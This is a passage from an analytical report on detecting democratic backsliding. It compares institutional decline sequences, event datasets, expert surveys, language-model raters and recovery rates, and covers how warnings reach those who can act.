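In one of Warode and colleagues' models, the three most important variables all concerned elections, including the independence of the election authority. This probably contradicts the weak result for elections less than it seems to, because the model predicted changes in V-Dem's categories, which depend partly on whether a country holds free, multiparty elections. Election variables therefore naturally help to predict those changes.

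### Which institutions decline first

Several studies have examined the order in which democratic institutions decline. In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022) studied 69 episodes of autocratization that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. Using a method from evolutionary biology, they compared 31 indicators of horizontal, vertical and diagonal accountability two at a time to find out which tended to fall first.

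The work of Juan Linz, a political scientist who studied democratic breakdowns in the 1970s, had led researchers to expect that a crisis of legitimacy would first cause governments to restrict speech and protest, then the executive would gather power, and finally elections would lose their meaning. In the data, the first two steps were reversed. Horizontal accountability, which comes from institutional checks on the executive, tended to fall first, followed by diagonal accountability, which comes from media and civil society, and then vertical accountability, which comes from elections. This order was clearer in countries with little experience of democracy. In countries with long experience, the indicators for media and civil society also tended to fall early.

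Sato and colleagues found that institutions weakened in much the same order in democracies that broke down and those that survived, with one important exception. When oversight of the executive, investigations by the legislature or the independence of the election authority weakened early, the episode typically ended in breakdown. The United States had fallen steeply on the first two indicators by 2025. This is a reason for concern but not a forecast, because a pattern drawn from 69 episodes over 120 years may fit a rich, old democracy poorly.

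A later version of the paper, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), covers one more year but only 63 episodes. Revised scores or a change in the selection rules could explain the difference. In either case, early-warning research depends on a list of past declines that keeps changing.

Wunsch and Blanchard (2022), in *Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies*, reached a more cautious conclusion. They studied 79 countries that had become democracies since 1974. For each year, they classified a country's elections, its media and civil society, and its courts and parliament with labels such as "partial attacks" or "dismantled". They then used an algorithm to group countries whose histories were similar in order, timing and duration.

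They found that backsliding "follows no universal template". It affected every safeguard in some countries and only one in others. Attacks on the media and civil society were prominent in several of the groups and tended to drive the broader decline, which makes diagonal accountability more central than horizontal accountability.

Institutions can decline in a typical order on average even if no single sequence fits every country. Suppose that legislative oversight falls first in 60 percent of declining countries and press freedom falls first in the other 40 percent. A study of averages would find that legislative oversight falls first, but a monitor that tracked only legislatures would detect the decline late in 40 percent of the countries.

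V-Dem's 2026 report contains the same tension. It says freedom of expression is often the first "domino" to fall, but elsewhere lists checks and balances among the first targets. Its figures don't show which declined first, because they only count how many countries have declined on each indicator since their backsliding episodes began. Media censorship had worsened in 32 of the 44 backsliding countries, repression of civil society in 30, and investigations by the legislature in 20. A monitor that relied on legislative investigations alone would have missed more than half of these countries, even if it detected backsliding early in the rest.

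### Combining several alarms

The safest reading of these studies is that a monitor should track the press, civil society, the legislature, the courts and the watchdogs separately. This would also cover courts and legislatures, which the EDI leaves out. But it would produce more false alarms, because noise could push any of the added indicators past its threshold.

Suppose a monitor tracks ten indicators in each of 179 stable countries, and each indicator has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given country is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, so the monitor would wrongly flag about 72 countries a year. If it required at least two indicators to fall in the same year, the chance would drop to about 9 percent, or about 15 countries. In practice, the number of wrongly flagged countries would be higher than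 15, because the same experts often rate several indicators and their errors are correlated.

Requiring a fall in two indicators would delay the warning in countries where the government weakens one institution at a time, as Hungary's did when it curbed the Constitutional Court in 2010. Waiting for a second year of decline on the same indicator would delay the warning by a year in every country. A monitor can avoid some of this delay by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. A fall in one indicator could prompt a researcher to check whether the ombudsman's post is vacant or court rulings are going unenforced, which wastes little effort if the alarm is false. Suspending aid or imposing sanctions should require a fall in several indicators, together with evidence from outside the index.

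## Faster measures from events, frequent surveys and language models

The public can learn that an ombudsman's post is vacant the day it happens, but an annual score may take 14 months to show it. Researchers have tried to shorten the delay by recording individual events, surveying experts several times a year, and having language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) do the rating instead of experts.

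### Sorting events into types

Baron and colleagues used the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED) to work out why two measures disagreed about Turkey. DEED puts each event into one of four types, according to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook* (2025):

- Precursors often come before erosion. In August 2021, for example, Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, answered a Supreme Court investigation by threatening to act outside the constitution.
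- Symptoms are erosion itself, such as packing a court.
- Resistance pushes back against erosion, as when a court rules against the executive or citizens protest.
- Destabilizing events, such as a coup, weaken an autocratic regime.

DEED counts an attack on a court as a symptom if the institution itself changed, and as a precursor if it did not. If the pensions minister called the judge an enemy of the people, that would be a precursor. If parliament then took away the court's power to hear pension claims, that would be a symptom. The court's original ruling for the pensioners would count as resistance.

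The record of resistance is the most useful part for measuring correction capacity because it shows institutions working under pressure. Baron and colleagues point out that standard indicators may not distinguish a country that faces no threats from one that defeats them as they arise.

However, DEED is slower than the annual indices. Version 7 came out in the autumn of 2025 and covers events through 2023. DEED's coders take events from Freedom House's annual reports and from case studies by university students, so most events must appear in a yearly report before DEED can include them. DEED does record the month of each event, which helps researchers work out when a warning would have been possible.

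### Why events don't add up to a score

DEED grew from 5,985 events in version 6 to 22,507 in version 7, mostly because the coders worked through Freedom House's reports for the first time. The difference between the two totals therefore doesn't measure a rise in erosion.

Adding up events within one version is also misleading, because DEED doesn't weight them by severity. Baron and colleagues note that a successful coup and a crackdown on one protest each count as one event. Suppose one country's president insults the courts in nine speeches, while another country's parliament passes one law that lets the justice minister choose every judge. A simple count makes the first country look nine times worse, even though the law is the more serious threat. If the law counts as much as five speeches, the first country still looks worse, but if it counts as much as twenty, the second does. A weighted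 total would therefore depend on the judgment of whoever sets the weights, just as a rating depends on the judgment of an expert.

An event count also differs from a score because a government that jails ten critics every year produces ten events a year, even if conditions have stopped getting worse. Baron and colleagues therefore recommend event data for studying how erosion happens in one country, and the indices for comparing countries.

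Baron and colleagues use Brazil as an example. Brazil's V-Dem score fell sharply after 2016 and by 2020 was at its lowest since 2000, while Little and Meng's index of observable indicators was at its highest. The number of events in DEED rose around Bolsonaro's 2018 election campaign. Baron and colleagues conclude that his threats mostly did not turn into action, and that V-Dem's experts probably overstated the decline. His election defeat in 2022 fits that conclusion. But threats can reduce correction capacity even if no institution changes, because a reporter who takes them seriously may drop a story.

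### Monthly measures from the news

Machine Learning for Peace, a project at the University of Pennsylvania, took events directly from news articles instead of waiting for annual reports. Moratz, Springman and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Civic Space in Developing Countries*, describe how it measured civic space, meaning the freedoms that people need to influence politics:

1. The researchers collected more than 120 million articles from 348 domestic news outlets in 65 developing countries and from 27 regional and global ones.
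2. Software translated each article and identified its main event and the country where it happened. The 20 event types include arrests, defamation cases and legal changes. The classifier learned from 9,875 examples that people had labelled twice, according to the project's slides (Machine Learning for Peace).
3. For each country and month, the project divided the number of articles about an event type by the number of all articles published, as Machine Learning for Peace's *Civic Space Data Dashboard* explains.

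The resulting score measures media attention, not the number of events. If 200 of a country's 10,000 articles in May report arrests, the score is 2 percent. If a football tournament adds 2,500 articles in June, the score drops to 1.6 percent even though the police arrested just as many people.

A bigger problem is that the method needs a working press. Suppose a country has two outlets that each publish 5,000 articles a month. The independent one devotes 4 percent of its articles to arrests and the pro-government one 0.5 percent, so the country's score for arrests is 2.25 percent. Then the government closes the independent outlet. The project would record the closure, since its definitions cover cases such as Tanzania's suspension of the newspaper *The Citizen* (Machine Learning for Peace's *Dimensions of Civic Space*). But from the next month the score for arrests would be 0.5 percent, as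 if arrests had fallen by more than three quarters. Counts of jailed journalists can fall for the same reason.

The project tried to correct for this by giving independent sources extra weight in countries where state-aligned media supplied more of the news. Machine Learning for Peace's *Civic Space Data & Forecasts* listed seven such countries in December 2022, including India and the Philippines. Weighting works only while some independent outlets survive. Foreign media are a poor replacement because they concentrate on high-profile events, according to PDRI-DevLab, the university lab behind the project. For example, they would probably report a massacre but not a vacancy in an ombudsman's post.

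Monthly data also need steady funding. The project lost its funding in February 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled a Defense Department research programme and dismantled the US Agency for International Development. Its data cover events through November 2024 (Machine Learning for Peace's *Civic Space*), and its forecasts stopped at the same point (INSPIRES's *Forecasts*).

### Surveying experts several times a year

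Bright Line Watch shortens the delay by asking experts more often. For its first survey, in February 2017, it invited 9,820 political scientists at 511 American institutions and received 1,571 responses, according to Bright Line Watch's *Our Work*. It has since run about three surveys a year. Respondents rate American democracy from 0 to 100 and answer more specific questions.

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gives the experts' average ratings since the 2024 election:

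| Survey | Average rating | Report published |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 67 | December 2024 |
| February 2025 | 55 | February 2025 |
| April 2025 | 53 | April 2025 |
| September 2025 | 54 | October 2025 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 58 | March 2026 |
| February–March 2026 | 57 | March 2026 |
| July 2026 | 60 | August 2026 |

The April 2025 rating was the lowest since the surveys began. The July 2026 rating was the highest of President Trump's second term but lower than every rating from the Biden years.

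With hundreds of respondents, chance has little effect on the average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 18 points, the average of the 568 experts who answered in July 2026 has a standard error of about 0.8 points, compared with 8 for a panel of five. Two surveys of the larger size would have to differ by more than about 2 points for the difference to stand out from chance. The rise from 57 to 60 would therefore stand out, but the change from 53 to 54 would not. However, a large sample does not reduce a bias that most political scientists share.

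### When readers could see the American decline

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and Bright Line Watch published a 12-point fall before the end of February. The annual measures took much longer:

| Measure | First publication showing the decline | Time since the inauguration |
|---|---|---|
| Bright Line Watch | February 2025 | Under 6 weeks |
| Rule of Law Index | October 2025 | About 9 months |
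| V-Dem and *Freedom in the World* | March 2026 | About 14 months |
| International IDEA's annual report | September 2026 | Almost 20 months |

The annual indices confirmed the direction of the change. Pew Research Center (2026) compared three annual evaluations of American democracy and found notable declines in all of them for 2025. Bright Line Watch's rating fell by 9 points between November 2024 and the survey at the end of 2025, less than the 18-point drop (out of 100) on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index but more than the 3-point drop at Freedom House.

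The surveys also show changes within a year. By the time V-Dem and Freedom House published their scores, Bright Line Watch's rating had risen 4 points from its April 2025 low. Neither annual index could show that low, because each gives only one score per year.

Experts' moods can influence this faster measure more than V-Dem's questions, because a general rating of democracy from 0 to 100 leaves each expert to decide what a 60 means. Some of the fall in February 2025 may have reflected respondents' fears about what would happen, since the president had been in office for only a few weeks. Bright Line Watch has found that experts tend to overestimate the risk of bad events, and it adjusts their forecasts accordingly. But by July 2026 the rating had recovered only 5 of the 12 points it had lost, so a brief shock cannot explain most of the fall.

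Ratings can also go out of date within days. Bright Line Watch's survey at the end of 2025 was still running when American forces struck Venezuela on 3 January and the government sent up to 2,000 more Homeland Security personnel to Minnesota on 6 January. Bright Line Watch held back the results, ran another survey and published both in March (*The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency*, 2026). That report put the first survey's ratings at 60, while the later series gives 58.

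The surveys are also irregular. Bright Line Watch ran none between November 2021 and October 2022, a gap nearly as long as the year between editions of an annual index. It also covers one country in depth, and few other countries have as many political scientists who can safely criticise their government.

The specific questions are more useful than the overall rating for measuring correction capacity. In July 2026, 55 percent of the experts said that the United States had free and fair elections but only moderate checks on power, and 41 percent said that it had unfair elections and weak checks. Nine in ten saw a threat to democracy in the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended the protection of independent agencies' leaders against removal by the president. That ruling directly affects watchdogs, but V-Dem's scores cannot reflect it before March 2027.

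### Trackers between annual reports

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, publishes an annual report on 174 countries and a monthly Democracy Tracker. The September 2026 report found that the United States had declined on nearly half of 30 indicators, but the report's data ended with 2025 (WYSO's *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (2026)). The Democracy Tracker covers important events in individual countries, so readers learn of them much sooner. But the annual scores don't change between reports, so readers still have to judge how much a vacant post or a new media law matters.

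Freedom House has started a similar service for the United States alone, the quarterly *US Democracy Tracker* (2026). Its first issue, published in November 2026, covered 1 July to 16 October, so events appeared about one to five months after they happened, much sooner than most events appear in *Freedom in the World*.

In exchange, the quarterly tracker provides less numerical detail. It gives each of eight categories a label such as "stable", "under pressure" or "serious concern". The first issue rated government accountability and freedom of the media, both central to correction, as "serious concern". Because this is the most severe label, any further decline in either category will show only in the text.

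### Language models as raters

A language model could in principle rate every country every month at little cost. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would give the same ratings as V-Dem's experts.

The researchers chose 54 expert-coded indicators, including court independence, legislative investigations and media self-censorship, and had the models rate 171 countries for 2023. For each rating, they gave the model V-Dem's question and answer scale word for word, named the country and year, and asked for a number without an explanation. They provided no examples and randomised the order of the countries. Of 9,234 questions, Llama failed to answer 45 and GPT-4o 5.

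| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with V-Dem's scores | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Highest correlation | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Average difference from V-Dem, in scale points | −0.28 | +0.50 |
| Direction of the difference | Lower in about 80% of countries | Higher in 97% of countries |

Both models' ratings were close to the experts' for countries on which the experts agreed with one another, such as Denmark and Switzerland. For countries on which the experts disagreed, which tend to be poorer and less democratic, GPT-4o's ratings were more pessimistic than the experts' and Llama's were more optimistic. The models were therefore least reliable for the countries where a second opinion would be most valuable. Weidmann and colleagues call these gaps differences rather than errors because nobody knows the true scores.

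As with human experts, a constant bias would not distort the trend if the same model rated every year. But companies often replace their models. Switching from Llama to GPT-4o would lower the average score by 0.78 points even if nothing in the world had changed. That is more than half the fall in V-Dem's US score for legislative investigations between 2023 and 2025.

Averaging the two models reduced the difference from V-Dem to about 0.1. This worked because one model happened to score below V-Dem (−0.28) and the other above it (0.50), which averages to 0.11. If both had scored above it, their errors would not have cancelled out. Weidmann and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how each model tends to err before combining them. That requires expert ratings for comparison, so language models could fill the months between expert surveys but would still need the surveys.

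Newer models have replaced both models in the study and may have smaller or different biases, so the numbers in the table should not be applied to them. Because the study covered a single year, it shows how well the models rated countries' levels but not whether they would detect a decline.

### Models that have read the indices

Ratings by a language model are circular if its training data included the scores it is supposed to reproduce. An early version of this problem appears in *Using NLP to measure democracy* (Marzagão 2015), which built an automated index from 42 million English-language news articles. The program learned from existing democracy ratings for 1992 which words went with high and low scores, then used those words to score later years. Any bias in the 1992 ratings could therefore pass into the automated ones.

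It is harder to tell what a modern language model has learned from. Weidmann and colleagues used V-Dem data released in March 2024, after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have been trained on the 2023 scores. But V-Dem had published its 2022 scores a year earlier, and most countries change little from one year to the next. A model that repeated last year's scores would be close to right almost everywhere and wrong about the few countries in sudden decline, which a monitor is meant to find. The moderate correlations and consistent biases suggest that GPT-4o and Llama were not just repeating scores, but they could still have learned V-Dem's judgments from news stories and country reports.

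Governments may also influence what models learn. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text used to train language models. A government that silences independent newspapers and publishes a great deal itself can change the mix of text about its country, which may change a model's rating. The articles' presence in FineWeb doesn't prove that models rate the governments behind them too favorably.

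A fair test would have the model rate events that happened after its training data ended:

1. The researchers choose a model and record the date on which its training data end.
2. They collect dated documents from the following months, such as court rulings, budgets and news reports, and remove any that mention an index's score.
3. The model rates each country before and after the new documents, without access to the web, where it could look up published ratings.
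4. The researchers publish the model's ratings before V-Dem releases its scores for the same period.
5. They compare the changes in the two sets of scores, and check whether the model did better than a forecast of no change.

The American decline of 2025 would be a poor test for a model trained after March 2026, because its training data could include V-Dem's report. Changes during 2026 would be a suitable test if the model's training ended early enough in the year. The test would still depend on the documents, and if a country's newspapers no longer report arrests, the model would have the same gap in its evidence as Machine Learning for Peace.

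V-Dem's vignettes offer a partial check on how strictly a model rates countries, because they describe invented countries with no published scores. If a model rates these countries lower than most experts do, it is probably strict with real countries too, provided the vignettes were not in its training data.

### Searching for events instead of rating countries

AI systems may be more useful for finding evidence than for giving scores. In December 2025 Bright Line Watch launched a forecasting tournament on the prediction platform Metaculus, with 39 questions about specific threats to American democracy. Each has written criteria for deciding whether the event occurred. Three AI forecasting systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, also gave probabilities.

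In two cases they found events that the human forecasters had missed. Human forecasters gave a 7 percent chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign within months of active service, but Preseen and FutureSearch found that a former vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress. FutureSearch also found a government contract worth more than $100 million for a company that had donated $1 million to a political group linked to the president. Metaculus then recorded that both events had happened.

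The systems also raised false leads. In four other cases, Preseen or FutureSearch gave a high probability based on evidence that Bright Line Watch found insufficient. FutureSearch, for example, gave an 85 percent probability that the administration would alter or delay a major economic indicator, compared with 25 percent from the human forecasters. If a monitor had fed these probabilities directly into a score, it would have recorded erosion that nobody had established. But each claim named a particular contract, candidate or decision, so a person could check and reject it, which isn't possible when a model returns only a score, such as a 2 for judicial independence.

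## Whether warnings come while erosion can still be reversed

Faster measures shorten the detection lag, but a warning comes in time only if the country can still repair the damage. Political scientists have studied past episodes of backsliding to estimate how often and how quickly countries recover. Their figures seem to contradict one another because they count different things.

### How often democracies survive

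*U-Turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience* (2025), a V-Dem policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, reports that 54 percent of democracies have had no episode of backsliding since 1994. Between 1994 and 2023, 64 episodes began in democracies, and 49 of these had a known outcome. Democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 (84 percent), meaning that V-Dem came to classify the country as an autocracy. Democracy returned fairly soon after about 22 of the 41 breakdowns (54 percent).

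Democracy therefore survived in 8 of the 49 finished episodes, broke down and returned in about 22, and broke down and had not returned in about 19. In roughly six out of ten episodes, the country stayed a democracy or became one again.

Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, counted 4,374 country-years since 1900 in which a democracy was not already backsliding. An episode of backsliding began in only 96 of them, or about 2 percent. But a democracy that faces a 2 percent risk every year has only a 55 percent chance of going thirty years without an episode, which is close to Nord and Lindberg's 54 percent. Since the end of the Cold War the yearly risk has been nearer 3 percent, which would lower that chance to 40 percent. However, some countries have had several episodes, so more of the others have had none than these calculations imply.

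### How 80 percent can break down and 70 percent recover

According to the policy brief, roughly 80 percent of democracies break down once backsliding sets in. A year later, Nord and colleagues wrote that countries had reversed roughly 70 percent of recent episodes of decline. Both figures can be right because a country can lose its democracy and then regain it. V-Dem counts a "U-turn" when a country stops declining and starts to improve within five years, whether or not democracy broke down in between. The 70 percent figure also includes episodes that began in autocracies, which the breakdown rate excludes.

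Of the ten countries that Nord and colleagues list as making a U-turn in 2025, Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland reversed their decline before democracy broke down. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia lost democracy and regained it, though Zambia has since fallen below the threshold for democracy again. Benin has improved slightly but is still an autocracy, and Thailand was an autocracy throughout.

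Somer and McCoy (2026) used a stricter count in *Alarm or Caution?*, a Carnegie Endowment article, and got a much bleaker result. Only 4 of 25 countries that had backslid since 1990 had regained their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. Of the other 21, democracy was still eroding in nine, six had begun to recover and then declined again, and six had only recently begun to recover.

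| Figure | Cases counted | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (Nord and Lindberg) | All democracies since 1994 | No episode at all |
| 16%, or 8 of 49 (Nord and Lindberg) | Finished episodes that began in democracies since 1994 | Democracy never broke down |
| 54%, or about 22 of 41 (Nord and Lindberg) | Breakdowns since 1994 | Democracy returned |
| About 70% (Nord and colleagues) | All recent episodes, including those in autocracies | The decline turned into an improvement |
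| 16%, or 4 of 25 (Somer and McCoy) | Countries with gradual backsliding since 1990 | The original score returned |

Somer and McCoy's count includes only declines that lasted at least five years and lowered a country's Liberal Democracy Index score by at least 0.1. To keep out coups, it also excludes declines of more than 0.084 in a single year. The American score fell by 0.18 in 2025, so this rule would probably exclude the United States once the count covers that year. Somer and McCoy place Poland among the four recoveries, but Nord and colleagues, using newer data, say it is still below its 2015 level.

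The share of democracies that never break down matters more for correction capacity than the share that eventually recover. V-Dem counts an episode as reversed even when democracy breaks down and returns five years later, but some of the pensioners would have died before anyone could hear their case.

### Rates calculated with hindsight

Researchers calculated these rates afterwards, from declines that had already become serious, so they are not the odds that a country faces when a warning first appears. V-Dem counts an episode only once a country has lost 0.1 on its Electoral Democracy Index, so a democracy that loses 0.06 and recovers is left out.

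Suppose that 100 democracies begin to slip. In 60 of them, courts or voters stop the decline before it reaches 0.1, the threshold for an episode. Of the other 40, 32 break down. The breakdown rate is 80 percent among episodes but 32 percent among all the democracies that began to slip. For a country on V-Dem's Watchlist, the right figure would lie somewhere in between.

The rates also depend on which edition of the data researchers use. Boese and colleagues had data up to 2019, and Nord and Lindberg had data up to 2023:

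| Episodes that began in democracies | Boese and colleagues | Nord and Lindberg |
|---|---|---|
| Total since 1900 | 96 | 99 |
| Known outcome | 84 | 84 |
| Democracy survived | 19 (23%) | 9 (11%) |
| Survivals before the early 1990s | 8 | 1 |
| Survivals since then | 11 | 8 |

Events after 2019 cannot have changed how many democracies survived before the 1990s, so the drop from eight to one must come from revised scores, different rules or both. Nord and Lindberg cite the earlier study for their "roughly 80 percent" since 1900, although their own count implies 89 percent. We can safely conclude that most democracies with a serious decline have broken down, but a difference of ten points between two periods or two studies means little.

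The current list of backsliding countries also looks grim, but countries that recover leave it, so those that stay on it for years are disproportionately failures. According to Nord and colleagues, 28 of the 44 countries on the list were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those democracies have broken down. Of the 13 that remain democracies, eight joined the list in 2025 or 2026, and only five have been on it longer.

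### Strong courts and survival

Boese and colleagues also looked for conditions that distinguish the democracies that survive backsliding. They first estimated which democracies begin to backslide, then which of those avoid breakdown, adjusting for backsliding countries not being a random sample. They measured almost every condition a year in advance to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect of the decline for a cause.

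Democracies with stronger judicial constraints on the government were less likely to start backsliding and less likely to break down once they had started. The difference was small at the first stage and much larger at the second. Legislative constraints had no statistically significant association with survival at either stage. Richer countries were less likely to start backsliding but no more likely to survive it. Countries with long experience of democracy had better odds at both stages.

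The study makes no firm causal claim. A government that has left the courts alone may be weaker or less determined than one that has packed them, in which case strong courts would accompany survival without causing it. The second stage rests on only 352 country-years, drawn from at most 82 episodes, so a few unusual countries could influence the result. However, changing the model and the thresholds for an episode gave much the same results.

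Even if the strength of the courts is only a sign, it helps a monitor judge how much time a country has left to reverse erosion. Judicial constraints in the United States were still high in 2025, so by this study's results the country is in a better position than the collapse of congressional oversight suggests.

Sato and colleagues found, less encouragingly, that early damage to legislative oversight typically precedes breakdown. This is compatible with Boese and colleagues' result, because they measured how strong a legislature was, while Sato's team measured when it weakened. A legislature that has always been weak may matter less than one that suddenly stops investigating.

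### How much of an electoral cycle remains

Nord and Lindberg conclude that acting within one electoral cycle, or four to six years, of the start of a decline seems critical. In successful recoveries, countries halted the decline after four years on average and reversed it after six. According to the policy brief, no democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia, has returned to its earlier level after breaking down in an episode of decline that lasted more than ten years.

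The four-to-six-year window is an average, and some countries took longer. Poland's decline began in 2015 and turned around with the 2023 election. The average also includes only countries that recovered. To show that early action causes recovery, researchers would also have to examine cases where early action failed, such as the Venezuelan opposition's attempts to remove Hugo Chávez in 2002 and 2003. Some governments may also be easier to remove early because they make mistakes. Nord and Lindberg say that where democracy survived, the leaders who attacked it had typically mismanaged the economy or become involved in high-level corruption.

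Hungary will test the ten-year limit. V-Dem dates its decline from 2010 and has classified it as an autocracy since 2018, yet voters removed Viktor Orbán's government in 2026. The change of government does not guarantee that the country will regain its earlier level of democracy, as Poland's slow repair shows.

The window can be compared with the dates on which V-Dem first listed countries as backsliding. The table takes four of the ten countries that joined the list in March 2026 and counts from January of the first year of decline:

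| Country | First year of decline | Time until listing | Left of four years | Left of six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 | 2 years 2 months | 1 year 10 months | 3 years 10 months |
| Slovakia | 2023 | 3 years 2 months | 10 months | 2 years 10 months |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | 5 years 2 months | None | 10 months |
| Croatia | 2013 | 13 years 2 months | None | None |

V-Dem listed five of the ten new countries within four years of the start of their decline and another two within six. It listed Cambodia, Croatia and Togo more than nine years after their declines began. Seven of the ten listings therefore came within the window for reversing erosion, which is a better record than the long lags suggest. However, that window is based on democracies, and at least one of the seven countries, Kuwait, was already an autocracy.

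Slovakia's listing on the 2025 Watchlist gave a year's extra notice. At that point, 1 year and 10 months of the shorter window remained, about as much as when the United States was listed.

Slow declines use up more of the time available to reverse them, but they also do less damage per year. Croatia had taken thirteen years to lose about as much on the Electoral Democracy Index as the United States lost in one, and it was still a democracy when V-Dem listed it. Its courts, newspapers and voters may be better able to respond than those of a country that has fallen much further in three years. The number of years since a decline began is therefore a poor guide to whether it can still be reversed, unless one also looks at which institutions still work.

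The date of the next election matters too. Bright Line Watch's first warning came with 47 months left in the presidential term that President Trump began in January 2025. V-Dem's scores came with 34 months left, eight months before the congressional elections of November 2026. That was enough notice for voters, but an opposition that had to find candidates and form alliances would have had to start before the annual scores appeared.

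### Who can act on a score

Index publishers can't order a government to do anything, so a score has to reach someone with the money, votes or legal powers to act on it. That person's delay in acting adds to the index's delay in detecting erosion.

The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government agency that gives grants to poorer countries, has used ratings by Freedom House and the World Bank to decide which countries are eligible. Such a rule gives governments a reason to care about their scores, but a fixed minimum has the same weakness as the labels Free and Partly Free. If an agency requires 18 points out of 40 for political rights, a country can fall from 36 to 20 and stay eligible, while another loses eligibility by falling from 18 to 17. If the rule also took into account the size of the fall, the agency would respond to the first country while it still had institutions worth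 protecting.

The European Union can withhold money from its own members. Since January 2021 it has had a regulation that allows it to suspend payments when breaches of the rule of law threaten its budget. A low index score is not enough to trigger it, because the EU has to establish the breach and the link to its money. The Hungarian case shows how long each step can take:

- **Warning:** In January 2012 Freedom House lowered Hungary's civil liberties rating because of threats to judicial independence, among other changes.
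- **Decision:** In December 2022 the EU's member states suspended about €6.3 billion in payments to Hungary.
- **Effect:** In May 2023 Hungary's parliament passed changes to strengthen judicial independence. That December the European Commission unblocked about €10 billion, which it had withheld under a separate rule.

Freedom House's warning came at most nine months after the acts it cited, but the EU took almost eleven years to decide on the suspension. For most of that time the EU had no regulation that allowed one, and once it did, its governments still had to agree to use it. Hungary changed its laws within about five months of the suspension, although the separate block on funds added to the pressure. A monthly index would have brought the warning forward by less than a year, while an earlier regulation would have done far more to help Hungary's courts recover sooner.

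According to Nord and Lindberg, foreign diplomatic pressure and support for democracy contributed to many reversals, but only where strong pro-democratic forces already existed inside the country.

Courts can act without waiting for an index, but they need a case. A judge cannot strike down a law because a country's score fell by 0.05. The score may help a judge see one person's dismissal as part of a pattern, but the ruling must rest on the law and the facts of that dismissal.

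Voters can act on a decline without knowing their country's index score. In Mauritius, the government censored the media and harassed journalists, and a wiretapping scandal exposed some of its methods. Voters replaced the government in the 2024 election. V-Dem's March 2025 report still listed Mauritius as backsliding, and only the 2026 edition recorded the recovery, the largest of the ten U-turns.

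Opposition parties may have the most use for an early warning, because they choose tactics long before an election. In March 2025, a few weeks after Bright Line Watch published its 12-point fall, the Democratic leader in the US Senate cooperated with the Republicans on a spending bill rather than block it and shut down much of the government. This angered many in his party. By late January 2026 the party was united in threatening a partial shutdown. Somer and McCoy attribute the change to a growing sense of danger and to the shock of immigration officers killing two American citizens in Minneapolis. V-Dem's and Freedom House's scores for 2025 came out too late to have prompted that decision.

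### Why a correct warning may change nothing

The American example shows that people can receive a warning and still disagree about whether it calls for an unusual response. Somer and McCoy call this "regime uncertainty". Institutions and politicians know how to respond to a coup, but when a government wins elections and passes its measures through parliament, its opponents have to decide whether they face policies they dislike or an attack on the system that would let them reverse those policies.

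Somer and McCoy divide democracy's defenders into three groups. "Cautioners" see some violations but no imminent danger, and rely on ordinary opposition in parliament and the courts. "Alarmists" see an imminent danger and want extraordinary measures such as general strikes or election boycotts. "Strategic alarmists" agree about the danger but avoid the most disruptive measures because they fear losing public support.

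Turkey's 2010 referendum divided people along these lines. The government put 26 constitutional amendments to a single vote. Most extended civil liberties and social rights, but several made it easier for the government to pack the judiciary. Many cautioners judged the amendments one by one and voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Alarmists saw the court amendments as part of a pattern and opposed the package, and some called for a boycott. Some strategic alarmists distrusted the government but voted yes, hoping to keep it on a democratic path.

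An index could not have settled that argument, because raters who wait for a law's effects would have lowered the score only after the referendum. A table of the amendments that affected the courts, published before the vote, would have been more useful to voters.

Alarm can also backfire. Chávez's opponents in Venezuela were right about the danger to democracy, but some of their responses made it worse. They tried a coup, a general strike and mass protests in 2002 and 2003, all of which failed. After losing a recall referendum in 2004, they called the result fraudulent and then struggled to persuade their supporters to vote in local elections. They boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, which helped Chávez's party take complete control of the legislature and later of the Supreme Court. The opposition did not win a legislative supermajority until 2015, when it finally coordinated its candidates.

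Publishers have reason to choose their words carefully, because some readers may conclude that voting is pointless if a headline says that a country is no longer a democracy. Somer and McCoy write that Turkish opposition politicians avoid complaining in public about unfair elections for this reason, though they admit in private how unfair the elections have become. Hungary's voters removed a government eight years after the country first counted as an autocracy in V-Dem's current data, so it would have been a mistake to treat that label as a reason not to vote.

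Voters may suspect that an opposition leader exaggerates the danger to win power, but Freedom House and V-Dem don't seek office. Their scores could therefore help cautioners and alarmists agree on the facts. In the American case, however, an alarmist could accurately cite V-Dem's 24 percent drop, and a cautioner could just as accurately cite Freedom House's 3-point drop.

In a longer study, Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Opposition and Resilience Strategies against Democratic Backsliding*, recommend watching for particular practices instead of waiting for a single decisive moment. Early signs include:

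- bundling unrelated measures into one bill to limit debate
- describing opponents as villains and not as rivals
- helping business allies buy critical media with cheap state loans or government contracts
- filling vacant judicial posts with loyalists

Working democracies do some of these things too, so the warning sign is that the practices become routine, occur together and no longer seem to need a justification. People can observe most of them as they happen, so an opposition party could use a list like this to spot erosion a year before an index score shows it. The list would also produce false alarms, because badly drafted reforms can look much like an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

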